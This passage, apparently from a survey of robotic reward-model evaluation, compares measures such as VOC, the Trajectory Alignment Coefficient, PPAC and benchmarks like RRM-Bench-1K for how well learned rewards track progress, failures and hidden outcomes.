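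ReTVL learns from time labels outside the retries. Around each retry, it learns from comparisons, in which the frames before and after should score higher than those at the marked moment. Qin and colleagues then compute VOC only on successes without retries and add four measures for recordings with them:

- **Drop AUC** measures whether large falls in the score are concentrated around retries. A fall is the difference between the current score and the highest score in the preceding second.
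- **Drop probability** is the share of retries near which the score falls unusually far for that recording.
- **Pre > Retry** is the share of retries where the average score over the preceding second is higher than the score at the marked moment.
- **Post > Retry** is the share where the average over the following second is higher.

The paper tests four models on four real-robot tasks, with 20 held-out recordings per task. RECAP-Value is the paper's own implementation of a model that learns from the number of steps left until success.

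| Model | VOC | Drop AUC | Drop probability | Pre > Retry | Post > Retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.264 | 0.612 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.237 | 0.435 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.372 | 0.721 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.797 | 0.874 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer has the highest VOC and the lowest Pre > Retry. In more than nine out of ten retries, its score at the marked moment was no lower than its average over the second before. A score that only tracked elapsed time would get 0 on Pre > Retry and 1 on Post > Retry, and Robometer's results are fairly close to that. Post > Retry is therefore informative only in combination with the other measures.

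VOC can improve while a model becomes less sensitive to mistakes. In one variant of ReTVL, Qin and colleagues replaced the comparisons with progress labels that they lowered by hand around each retry. VOC rose from 0.987 to 0.994, but Pre > Retry fell from 0.740 to 0.486.

The difference matters when researchers use the scores to choose training data. Qin and colleagues split recordings into short sequences of actions and weighted each sequence by the rise in its score. Robometer's scores gave positive weights to 90% of the sequences that people had marked as harmful, compared with 21% for ReTVL's scores. Policies trained with ReTVL's weights succeeded in 80% of real-robot trials, compared with 63% for RECAP-Value's weights and 41% for equal weights. The policy comparison did not include Robometer.

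ReTVL has an advantage on the retry measures because its training comparisons teach the same drop and rebound that the measures test for. The policy results are more independent evidence, although they cover only four tasks with 20 trials each. When labeling retries, Qin and colleagues excluded collisions, corrections that didn't help, objects that fell out of reach, and cases where the robot first grasped the wrong object. A model can therefore do well on both VOC and the retry measures and still reward a robot for shelving the wrong object, such as the blue mug.

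## Agreement with rankings of better and worse trajectories

If the instruction is to shelve the red mug, a person can tell that a robot that shelves it has done better than one that shelves the blue mug, without scoring either attempt. Researchers can then check whether a reward model gives the better attempt the higher return. This check covers failed attempts, which a check against the order of frames in expert videos does not.

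Rankings are especially useful for messy attempts, whose progress is hard to score frame by frame. If a robot lifts a mug, drops it and lifts it again, most people would still rank the attempt below a clean success and above one in which the arm never moved.

A ranking contains less information than a set of scores. It doesn't show whether the better attempt was slightly or vastly better. It also compares whole attempts, so it doesn't show which moments made one better than the other. A reward model can reward the robot for hovering over the table and still rank every pair of attempts correctly.

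### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking. It is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y) )

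P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. TAC is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose a person ranks four attempts at "put the red mug on the shelf", and the reward model can't tell red from blue:

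| Attempt | Person's rank | Return under the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A: red mug upright on the shelf | 1 | 9 |
| B: red mug on the shelf, on its side | 2 | 7 |
| C: red mug dropped on the way | 3 (tied) | 4 |
| D: blue mug upright on the shelf | 3 (tied) | 9 |

Four attempts make six pairs. The reward model and the person both rank A above B, A above C and B above C, so P is 3. The model ranks D above B, while the person ranks B above D, so Q is 1. The model ties A with D, and the person ties C with D, so X and Y are both 1. TAC is therefore 2/√(5 × 5), or 0.4. Without D it would be a perfect 1, because only D reveals the confusion about colour.

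Rescaling a reward doesn't change its TAC. Potential-based shaping doesn't either, as long as the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. If one attempt starts with the mug in the gripper and another with the mug in a cupboard, shaping can shift their returns by different amounts and reverse their order.

TAC can also capture some information about how much better one outcome is than another, because people can rank mixtures of outcomes. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so this reward ranks it above the parked car. Someone who would rather leave the car parked disagrees, and a reward can match that preference only if the penalty for a crash is more than 90. Ranking the three outcomes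 individually would not reveal this disagreement, because a crash comes last whether the penalty is 50 or 500.

### Tuning and training with TAC

In the 2025 study, eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated world. Their success rate at picking one that trained a good policy was 41% higher with TAC than when they saw only the reward functions. TAC also reduced their reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having it.

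In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the TAC.

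Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% in the group without it. Muslimani and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. In a group of five people, one reward whose policy always landed and four whose policies never did would give a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 points. The work was still slow, with participants adjusting the weights 44 times on average with TAC and 50 times without it.

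The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise TAC directly. TAC itself is unsuitable as a training signal because it changes in jumps, and a small adjustment to the reward usually leaves every pair in the same order. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh( α · (G₁ − G₂) )

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. As α grows, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, and the average approaches TAC.

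This also limits the effect of a wrong label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from comparisons, a pair whose returns differ by 100 in the wrong direction adds about 100 to the loss. With Soft-TAC, it adds at most 2. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, random labelling errors don't change which reward is optimal, as long as each pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. In Lunar Lander and two other simulated control tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC matched or outperformed those trained with cross-entropy. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the Soft-TAC models captured more distinct driving styles.

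As with VOC, a fair test of a reward trained this way needs new data and varied comparisons. In the Lunar Lander study, the trajectories came from agents trained on different reward functions, to give a range of behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used TAC to compare learned rewards with a known true one on 500 trajectories from successive stages of a policy trained on the true reward. These trajectories range from clumsy to competent, but they may not include the odd behaviour that a policy would discover by exploiting a flaw in the learned reward.

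### A ranking built from demonstrations

Two trajectories per starting point can be enough to construct a longer ranking automatically. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, do this for their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They start from pairs in which one trajectory is preferred and the other rejected. They assume that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward. The method has four steps:

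1. Estimate the expert's action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. An existing algorithm, SPOIL, searches for values that make the expert's actions look better than a rival policy's, moves the rival towards high-value actions, and repeats.
2. Clone the rejected behaviour by training a policy to reproduce the actions in the rejected trajectories.
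3. Improve this policy in small steps towards the expert. Each step changes the probability of every action according to

   π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp( A(s, a) / α ) / Z(s)

   where A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. A larger α means a smaller step, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Run every policy from the same starting states and rank the policies by their average return under the reward model being tested. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were built, averaged over the starting states.

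Suppose the rejected policy picks the red mug 20% of the time and the blue one otherwise. Red has a value of 1 and blue has a value of 0. With α = 1, the policy's successors pick the red mug 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% of the time. A reward for fetching the red mug ranks the five policies in the order they were constructed and gets a PPAC of 1.

Wang and colleagues tested five rewards in DoorKey, a grid world where an agent fetches a key to open a door, and in the running task HalfCheetah. The rewards were the true reward, a shaped copy of it, two that added a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal, and an uninformative one. The rejected trajectories came from a half-trained version of the expert.

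| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True, with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the flawed rewards from the sound ones, while TAC gives the first four a perfect score. But TAC's test was easier, because it only compared the expert with the half-trained policy. If people had also ranked some intermediate policies, TAC could have detected the same disagreements. The result supports using finer rankings, whichever coefficient is used.

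The scores also depend on how the ranking is constructed. Wang and colleagues replaced their improvement steps with an expert clone that received increasing amounts of noise. In DoorKey, the true reward then scored 0.83 and the reward with the small bonus scored 0.91. When they instead used successive stages of adversarial imitation training, both rewards scored 0.98 in HalfCheetah.

A constant reward scores −0.94 in DoorKey, although a reward without information should score near zero. This is probably because episodes end at the goal. Better policies finish sooner and collect a positive constant fewer times, so the constant ranks them below worse ones.

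### Does every step improve the policy?

PPAC relies on the policies improving in the order they are constructed. Wang and colleagues claim to prove that each exact step raises the policy's true value in every state. This claim is too strong, even if the expert is optimal and the action values are known exactly.

Suppose a robot can leave the mug on a nearby tray, which is worth 0.5, or try the shelf. At the shelf it either places the mug, which is worth 1, or drops it, which is worth 0. The expert always tries the shelf and always succeeds. The rejected policy tries the shelf half the time and then places the mug in only 1% of cases. With α = 1, the first five policies are:

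| Policy | Tries the shelf | Places the mug once there | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.255 |
| 2 | 62% | 3% | 0.205 |
| 3 | 73% | 7% | 0.185 |
| 4 | 82% | 17% | 0.229 |
| 5 | 88% | 36% | 0.373 |

The robot learns to try the shelf before it learns to place the mug there, so its return drops for two steps. On these five policies, the true reward would get a PPAC of only 0.30. By contrast, the return the robot would get if it chose one action and the expert then took over rises at every step. The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 show that such dips were rare in the two experiments, but checking that they are rare requires the true reward.

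Demonstrations also don't determine the action values uniquely. Anyone who knew those values and how the environment responds to actions could calculate the true reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of each action, but a perfect expert's demonstrations are consistent with many rewards. They don't show, for instance, whether shelving the blue mug is better or worse than smashing the red one. If SPOIL gets these two in the wrong order, the early policies may replace a harmless mistake with a serious one and still count as improvements.

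Real demonstrators aren't optimal either. If the expert grips every mug by the rim and sometimes drops one, the constructed policies will gradually adopt that grip. A correct reward function that gives higher reward for gripping the handle could then be scored lower because it doesn't match the ranking of those policies.

For the same reason, PPAC is poorly suited to detecting overfitting to the demonstrations. The policies become steadily more like the expert, so a reward that measures only resemblance to the expert could rank them almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is meaningful only within what the trajectories cover, and that poor value estimates undermine the guarantee.

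The method avoids training a policy for each reward model, but it still has to run policies of its own. In HalfCheetah, 20 policies and 50 pairs of trajectories would make 1,000 combinations of policy and starting state, each requiring at least one rollout. That many rollouts would be easy to run in a simulator but not on a robot arm.

### Human rankings of real robots

Tian and colleagues took their rankings from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites test policies on real robots, using tasks of their own choosing. An evaluator writes an instruction, and several randomly selected policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy produced it. The evaluator also picks the better of two rollouts and writes a short explanation.

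The researchers tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (using GPT-5). They added up each model's rewards over a rollout and counted how often the totals ranked two rollouts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would match the human order half the time.

On pick-and-place tasks, the three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly. Their accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s when the robot had to reorient an object or pour from a container. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%. Without ties, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.5, and 55% to 0.1.

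This is direct evidence that reward models can follow progress in expert videos and still misjudge ordinary attempts. But the decline on harder tasks has more than one possible cause. Any difference in the human scores counts as a preference, so a pair scored 61 and 60 has the same weight as one scored 100 and 0. If attempts at tool use tend to be closer in quality, their order is harder to judge, even for a second evaluator.

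Adding up rewards can also bias rankings toward longer trajectories. If a progress score rises evenly from near 0 to 1, its total is 5.5 over ten frames and 10.5 over twenty. A slow success then ranks above a fast one, unless the researchers sample the same number of frames from each.

Tian and colleagues next tested whether adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt would help. Written descriptions of typical failures, summarized from the evaluators' comments, made little or no difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes are easy to see, but not on tool use.

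Accuracy on the hardest tasks improved only when the prompt also contained a reward for every moment of a failed attempt. No such labels existed, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and used the worse rollout's scores as the example. This raised accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the tested tasks, so developers can expect similar gains once they have collected failures on a task, but the gains may be smaller on a new task.

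### Two benchmarks with quality labels

Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench from 2,831 episodes by 14 types of robot. Models grade the end of each episode on the five-point scale used for RoboReward. About a third of the episodes are RoboArena rollouts, with the evaluators' scores converted to grades. The rest come from successful demonstrations, many of them cut short or paired with a new instruction. None of the task descriptions appear in RoboReward's training data.

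The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct grade. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
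| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Results also varied widely between sources of video. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one collection from Berkeley and 1.394 on another. The overall figure gives each collection equal weight, so the RoboArena rollouts account for only about a twentieth of the score, although they make up a third of the episodes.

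One person checked each label in the benchmark, and Lee and colleagues discarded those the checker rejected. The checker saw each proposed grade with an explanation by GPT-5 mini, which had already screened the artificial examples. This may explain some of GPT-5 mini's high rank, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions and the screening removed examples where GPT-5 mini disagreed with the label. GPT-5 mini beats Qwen3-VL 8B by a wide margin overall but does slightly worse on the RoboArena rollouts, where the grades originally came from human evaluators.

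A low error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Suppose the correct grades of four attempts are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1 and ranks the attempts perfectly. One that outputs 2, 1, 4 and 3 has the same average error, but its Kendall coefficient is only 0.33.

Liang and colleagues, the developers of Robometer, measured rankings directly. Their test set RBM-EVAL-OOD contains failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks, recorded at three universities and absent from the training data of every model tested. The text of their paper gives its size as 976 trajectories, while the itemised list adds up to 571. They compared the final reward of each attempt with the order of the quality labels using Kendall's tau-a, which divides P − Q by the total number of pairs. They also calculated VOC on the successful videos, using Pearson's coefficient:

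| Reward model | VOC | Kendall's tau-a |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine, without a goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The differences between versions of Robometer are more informative than its lead over other models. A version trained only on progress labels had a VOC of 0.93 but a tau of 0.31. Also training it to compare trajectories raised tau to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64, while VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Checking only the order of frames, as VOC does, would have missed this improvement.

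Comparisons with RoboReward are harder to interpret. It was trained to grade whole episodes, but Liang and colleagues ran it on single frames. Its five grades also produce ties, which lower tau-a. For example, if it grades a failure as 1 and grades a mediocre attempt and a success both as 5, its tau-a is 0.67 even though it puts no pair in the wrong order.

When Robometer directly compared two videos of different quality, it chose the better one in 82.5% of pairs. GPT-5 mini, which was given only the final frame of each video, did so in 55.5%.

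How the models rank against each other depends on the test. The larger version of RoboReward is clearly better than the smaller one on RoboRewardBench but slightly worse on RBM-EVAL-OOD. ReWiND ordered more than 70% of pick-and-place pairs correctly in Tian and colleagues' test but did no better than chance here, though the two teams had trained it on different data. Lee's and Liang's teams also trained robot policies on their models' rewards, which provides a separate kind of evidence.

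The labels in RBM-EVAL-OOD also have a weakness. For several of the robots, the researchers recorded at least two attempts at each quality level. If an operator fails on purpose, the failure may be more obvious than the mistakes a policy makes.

### How far to trust the raters

These tests treat human judgement as the ground truth, so raters' errors limit what the tests can measure. Suppose two people independently rank the same pairs and agree on 80% of them. If they are equally reliable, each is right about 89% of the time, and a perfect reward model would appear only 89% accurate when compared with either of them. Without the rate of agreement between raters, we can't tell how much of the error behind an accuracy of 60% on tool use comes from the reward model.

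People can also disagree because they value different things. One person may care most about speed, another about gentleness and a third about a tidy result. If they rank three attempts from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward can satisfy all three majorities, because if A's return is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's. The best possible TAC is 0.33. TAC's definition assumes that the human preferences contain no such cycles, which is more plausible for one person than for a group.

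Labelling takes time, but Tian and colleagues argue that collecting the robot's attempts takes the most effort. A language model can produce thousands of answers in parallel for people to compare, whereas a robot has to carry out each attempt in real time while someone keeps it safe and resets the scene. Ranking 20 attempts by comparing every pair takes 190 judgements, but evaluators can instead rank them by scoring each attempt once. TAC also accepts partial rankings, so evaluators can skip some pairs, though they may skip the ones that would expose a flaw in the reward function.

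Raters who work from video also can't judge what the camera doesn't show, such as a crack on the far side of the mug or a grip that is about to slip. Tian and colleagues consider the objection that reward models fail because they lack touch and sound, and reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without measurements of force. This reply is fair for spilled nuts or a collision with a bowl, which are visible in the recording, but weaker where the evaluator was in the room and could inspect the mug afterwards.

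Adding more raters would average out careless mistakes, but not mistakes that most raters share. The proof that Soft-TAC tolerates wrong labels requires each pair to be labelled correctly more often than not. If the camera hides the crack, most raters may prefer the attempt that broke the mug, and a reward model trained on their answers will learn to score that attempt higher. Such cases are also scarce in RoboRewardBench, because its automatic screening was instructed to reject artificial examples in which key details were not visible.

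## Tests on real failures, reversals and hidden outcomes

A ranking of whole attempts doesn't show whether a reward model's score rises and falls at the right moments. When Tian and colleagues ran ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine on their video of the lid that knocks into a bowl, the scores from all three rose through the collision. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

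Tests for this error use recordings in which the usual signs of progress, such as motion, elapsed time or a finished grasp, don't match the state of the task. Researchers specify only which of two moments or attempts should score higher, so they don't need a true progress value. Nie and colleagues give such rules for several kinds of event. If a robot drops a mug and picks it up again, the frames in between should score lower than both the last frame before the drop and the frame where the robot recovers the mug. During a stall, the score should stay about the same. If the robot makes no more progress before the recording ends, no later frame should score higher than the frame where it last made progress.

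RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published with their survey of robotic reward models in November 2026, applies this idea to 27 reward models. (Robometer comes from a different team, whose first author is also named Liang.) The benchmark has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, and none of the failures were staged. Many of the videos reuse an attempt, showing it from another camera or pairing it with a narrower instruction. Judging by the proportions the survey reports, there are fewer than 220 separate attempts.

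### From marked events to a reference score

The researchers produce a score for every moment of a recording in three steps:

1. They divide each instruction into task units and write down when a unit earns credit and when it loses it. An object that must stay in place loses its credit if the robot later moves it. A required action keeps its credit after the robot has moved on.
2. Annotators go through the recording and mark the time of each completion, failed attempt, loss and retry. A model proposes events, and the annotators accept or reject them and add any that it missed.
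3. A program applies the rules to the marked events and calculates the score over time.

Suppose the instruction is to put a red mug and a blue mug on the shelf, and each mug is worth half the credit. The program calculates a task-state score as the reference and, for comparison, an action-history score that adds up credit for completed actions.

| Event | Task-state score | Action-history score |
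|---|---|---|
| The robot shelves the red mug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its arm knocks the red mug off | 0 | 0.5 |
| It shelves the blue mug | 0.5 | 1 |

In a real recording, a robot putting books back on a shelf sweeps a shelved book and the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds. The task-state score drops to 0, while the action-history score ends at 0.25. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine reward models on this recording. Five dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell, but PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, two models trained to analyse robot videos, ended higher than they were before the fall.

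### Four ways for appearances to mislead

The benchmark groups its hard cases into four suites. The Action–Effect suite contains movements that look successful but change nothing, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. In one recording, a robot makes the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and the can later tips over. The scores from six of the nine plotted models stayed the same or rose after the failed watering.

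In the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, the robot may handle objects competently but still break a condition of the instruction. For example, one robot released a product into the wrong basket. The score from Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose VLM, rose to full progress. Only VLAC-Cut's score ended near zero.

The Persistence/Reversal suite compares achievements that last with ones the robot later undoes, and also includes conditions the robot never achieves. In a flower-arranging task, three attempts fail before two flowers stay in the vase, so the reference ends at 0.5. Scores from two versions of Robo-Dopamine fell at each failure and ended near the reference, while scores from VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 rose through every failure.

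The Visibility suite mostly pairs a camera view that shows the outcome with one that hides it. In one successful attempt, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes it, but the wrist camera doesn't show the opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the front camera's video a final score of 1.00 and the wrist camera's video 0.04. The correct response to the wrist video would be to abstain or report high uncertainty, because a score of 0.04 means that the robot has achieved almost nothing. In the other three suites, the benchmark specifies only which attempt or moment should score higher.

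### Measuring whether scores fall

Liang and colleagues compared each model's scores at one-second intervals with the task-state reference. They used the 17,381 steps on which the reference changes, of which 1,702 are falls. Precision is the share of a model's predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that it predicts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

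F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. RoboReward-4B has a precision of 0.209 and a recall of 0.044 for falls, so its F1 for falls is only 0.072. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. A predictor that always predicts "rising" is right on 90.2% of steps, which gives it an F1 of 0.949 for rises, 0 for falls and a Macro-F1 of 0.474.

The table shows some of the results. Tau-a is again Kendall's coefficient for the final scores. The two general-purpose VLMs at the bottom received all the frames of a video in order.

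| Model | VOC | Tau-a | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.241 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.554 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 | 0.437 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 0.541 |
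| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 | 0.596 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 | 0.624 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.553 |

Elapsed time has a higher VOC than every model and detects no falls. The always-rising predictor has a higher Macro-F1 than 9 of the 18 specialised single-camera models. VOC still carries some information, since in about two-thirds of pairs of specialised models, the one with the higher VOC also detected falls better.

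The models detect falls poorly for different reasons. RoboReward has only five grades, and its output stays the same on 73% of the steps. The test counts each of these steps as an error, whether the task advanced or regressed. TOPReward detects half of the falls, but it also predicts a fall on 44% of the steps where the task advances. Its precision is 0.111, barely above the 0.098 expected from random guessing.

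Robometer's result looks worse than the examples from its developers, Liang and colleagues, in which its progress score decreases sharply after the robot drops or spills something. The benchmark counts every fall, not just examples that illustrate what the model can do. It also ran Robometer on eight frames per video and filled in the values between them, so it could miss a brief fall between two frames.

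Another team found a similar gap between VOC and sensitivity to failure without paying for frame-by-frame labels. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*, used recordings in which a person supervises the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. They treat the frames before the takeover as failure and the frames after it as recovery. For two frames from the failing part, they train their model with the penalty

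max(0, Δ + m)

where Δ is the predicted progress from the earlier frame to the later one and m is a small positive margin. The penalty disappears once Δ is below −m, so the model learns that progress should be negative but gets no target for how negative. On real-robot tasks, an existing model called RECAP had a VOC of 99.7 out of 100 but scored 54.7 on a measure of detecting drops in progress, which is close to chance. ProgressFlip scored 99.9 and 85.4, though it had trained on takeovers and RECAP's training objective did not use them in this way.

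### Why wrong placements are harder to detect than drops

Most of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K come from ordinary fumbling:

| Cause of the fall | Number of one-second steps |
|---|---|
| A failed attempt ends | 863 |
| The robot drops an object or fails to release it properly | 704 |
| The robot undoes something it had achieved | 66 |
| The robot puts an object in the wrong place | 54 |
| The robot completes an action without its effect | 15 |

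To compare causes fairly, Liang and colleagues take the share of each cause's falls that a model catches and subtract the share of all steps on which it predicts a fall. A model that predicts falls at random on a quarter of all steps will catch about a quarter of both the drops and the wrong placements by chance.

After drops and failed releases, the general-purpose VLMs predicted a decline in task progress 10 to 36 percentage points more often than they did overall. After wrong placements, none exceeded its overall rate by more than 4 points. Specialised models did somewhat better, with Robometer and the smaller version of VLAC exceeding their overall rates by 19 points, but none detected more than half of the wrong placements.

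Liang and colleagues suggest that dropping an object looks like a setback even to someone who hasn't read the instruction, because the object was in the gripper and is now on the table. But putting a mug on the wrong shelf involves the same approach, release and retreat as putting it on the right one, so the mistake is visible only by comparison with the instruction. This is another example of the problem of overfitting to the demonstrations.

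They also point out that 19 of 26 models had a lower Macro-F1 than the always-rising predictor on the constraint suite, more than on any other suite. This is weaker evidence, because 21 of 26 also scored below it on a control group of clean successes, where nearly every predicted fall is a false alarm. The comparison by cause avoids this problem, but it is based on only 54 steps.

Models responded more clearly when the robot undid an earlier achievement. Robometer detected 55% of these falls in progress, 40 percentage points above its rate for all falls. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised single-camera model at detecting falls in general, detected 15%, and RoboReward detected none. But all 66 of these steps come from seven attempts, so one or two unusual recordings could change the models' ranking.

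### Final scores are more reliable

Many of the same models are good at comparing finished attempts. For 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete. It was in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. TOPReward did worse than chance, at 38%.

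Final scores also work as a filter for training data. Every attempt in the top tenth by Robometer's final score was fully complete. In RoboReward's top tenth, 93% were fully complete, although RoboReward detects almost no falls. In a random selection, 47% would be complete.

Reward models can still give failed attempts high scores. The survey measures false credit as the share of failed attempts whose final score is at least as high as the median for complete attempts at the same task. On the failures in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites, false credit was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for the larger version of VLAC. There were only 34 such failures, so each one changes a model's figure by about 3 percentage points. The large differences are still informative, and VLAC-Cut's result shows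 that a model can detect falls comparatively well and still give a failed attempt as high a final score as a typical complete one.

A developer who only wants to discard bad recordings could therefore reasonably use RoboReward, but it would be a poor choice for alerting an operator when a robot loses its grip. Training a policy on the score is even more demanding. Liang and colleagues cite a study, CriticHack, in which such training could increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

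### Two frames or the whole video

Liang and colleagues queried the general-purpose VLMs in two ways. A pair query shows two frames taken one second apart and requires the answer +1 or −1. A sequence query shows all the frames in order and asks for a completion percentage for each. The same model gave quite different results:

| GPT-6.1 Sol | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
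|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair query | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.632 |
| Sequence query | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.553 |

All seven VLMs had higher recall and lower precision with pair queries than with the whole video. With only two frames and no option to answer "unchanged", a model has to label even a slight movement as a rise or a fall, so it catches more real setbacks but raises more false alarms. A model that sees the whole video can recognise a small backward movement as part of a successful approach, though it also tends to overlook brief setbacks.

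The scoring rule also affects the comparison because it counts ties as errors, and in sequence queries the VLMs gave neighbouring frames the same percentage on 16% to 61% of the steps. This is why GPT-6.1 Sol's Macro-F1 is lower for sequence queries even though its falling F1 is higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Macro-F1 of 0.621 with pair queries, 0.564 with sequence queries and 0.528 with GVL's shuffled frames. The amount of context and the form of the answer change together, so these results don't show how much each contributes.

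Two frames are not enough for some judgements. If a robot takes a red mug off a shelf, it may be undoing its work or making room for another object, and only the earlier frames show which. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot videos, includes a test of cases that depend on history. Robometer, which reads a sequence of frames, correctly identified 90.1% of the falls, compared with 40.8% for Robo-Dopamine, which compares pairs of frames. They are different models trained on different data, so the input format may not explain the whole gap.

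### When the camera misses the outcome

Of the 1,117 videos, 715 show enough to judge the task, 374 show only part of what is needed and 28 show too little. Liang and colleagues compared videos that showed full and reduced evidence of the same attempt, using the same reference score for both. Reduced evidence lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 models, by up to 0.129.

In 22 of the videos, nothing relevant to the task is visible. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs still labelled 55% to 99% of the steps as progress. None of the interfaces tested has an option for missing evidence, and the pair prompt states this and requires the model to choose the better-supported direction. The result therefore shows that these scores are unsafe to use when the view is blocked, but it doesn't show that the VLMs can't detect a blocked view.

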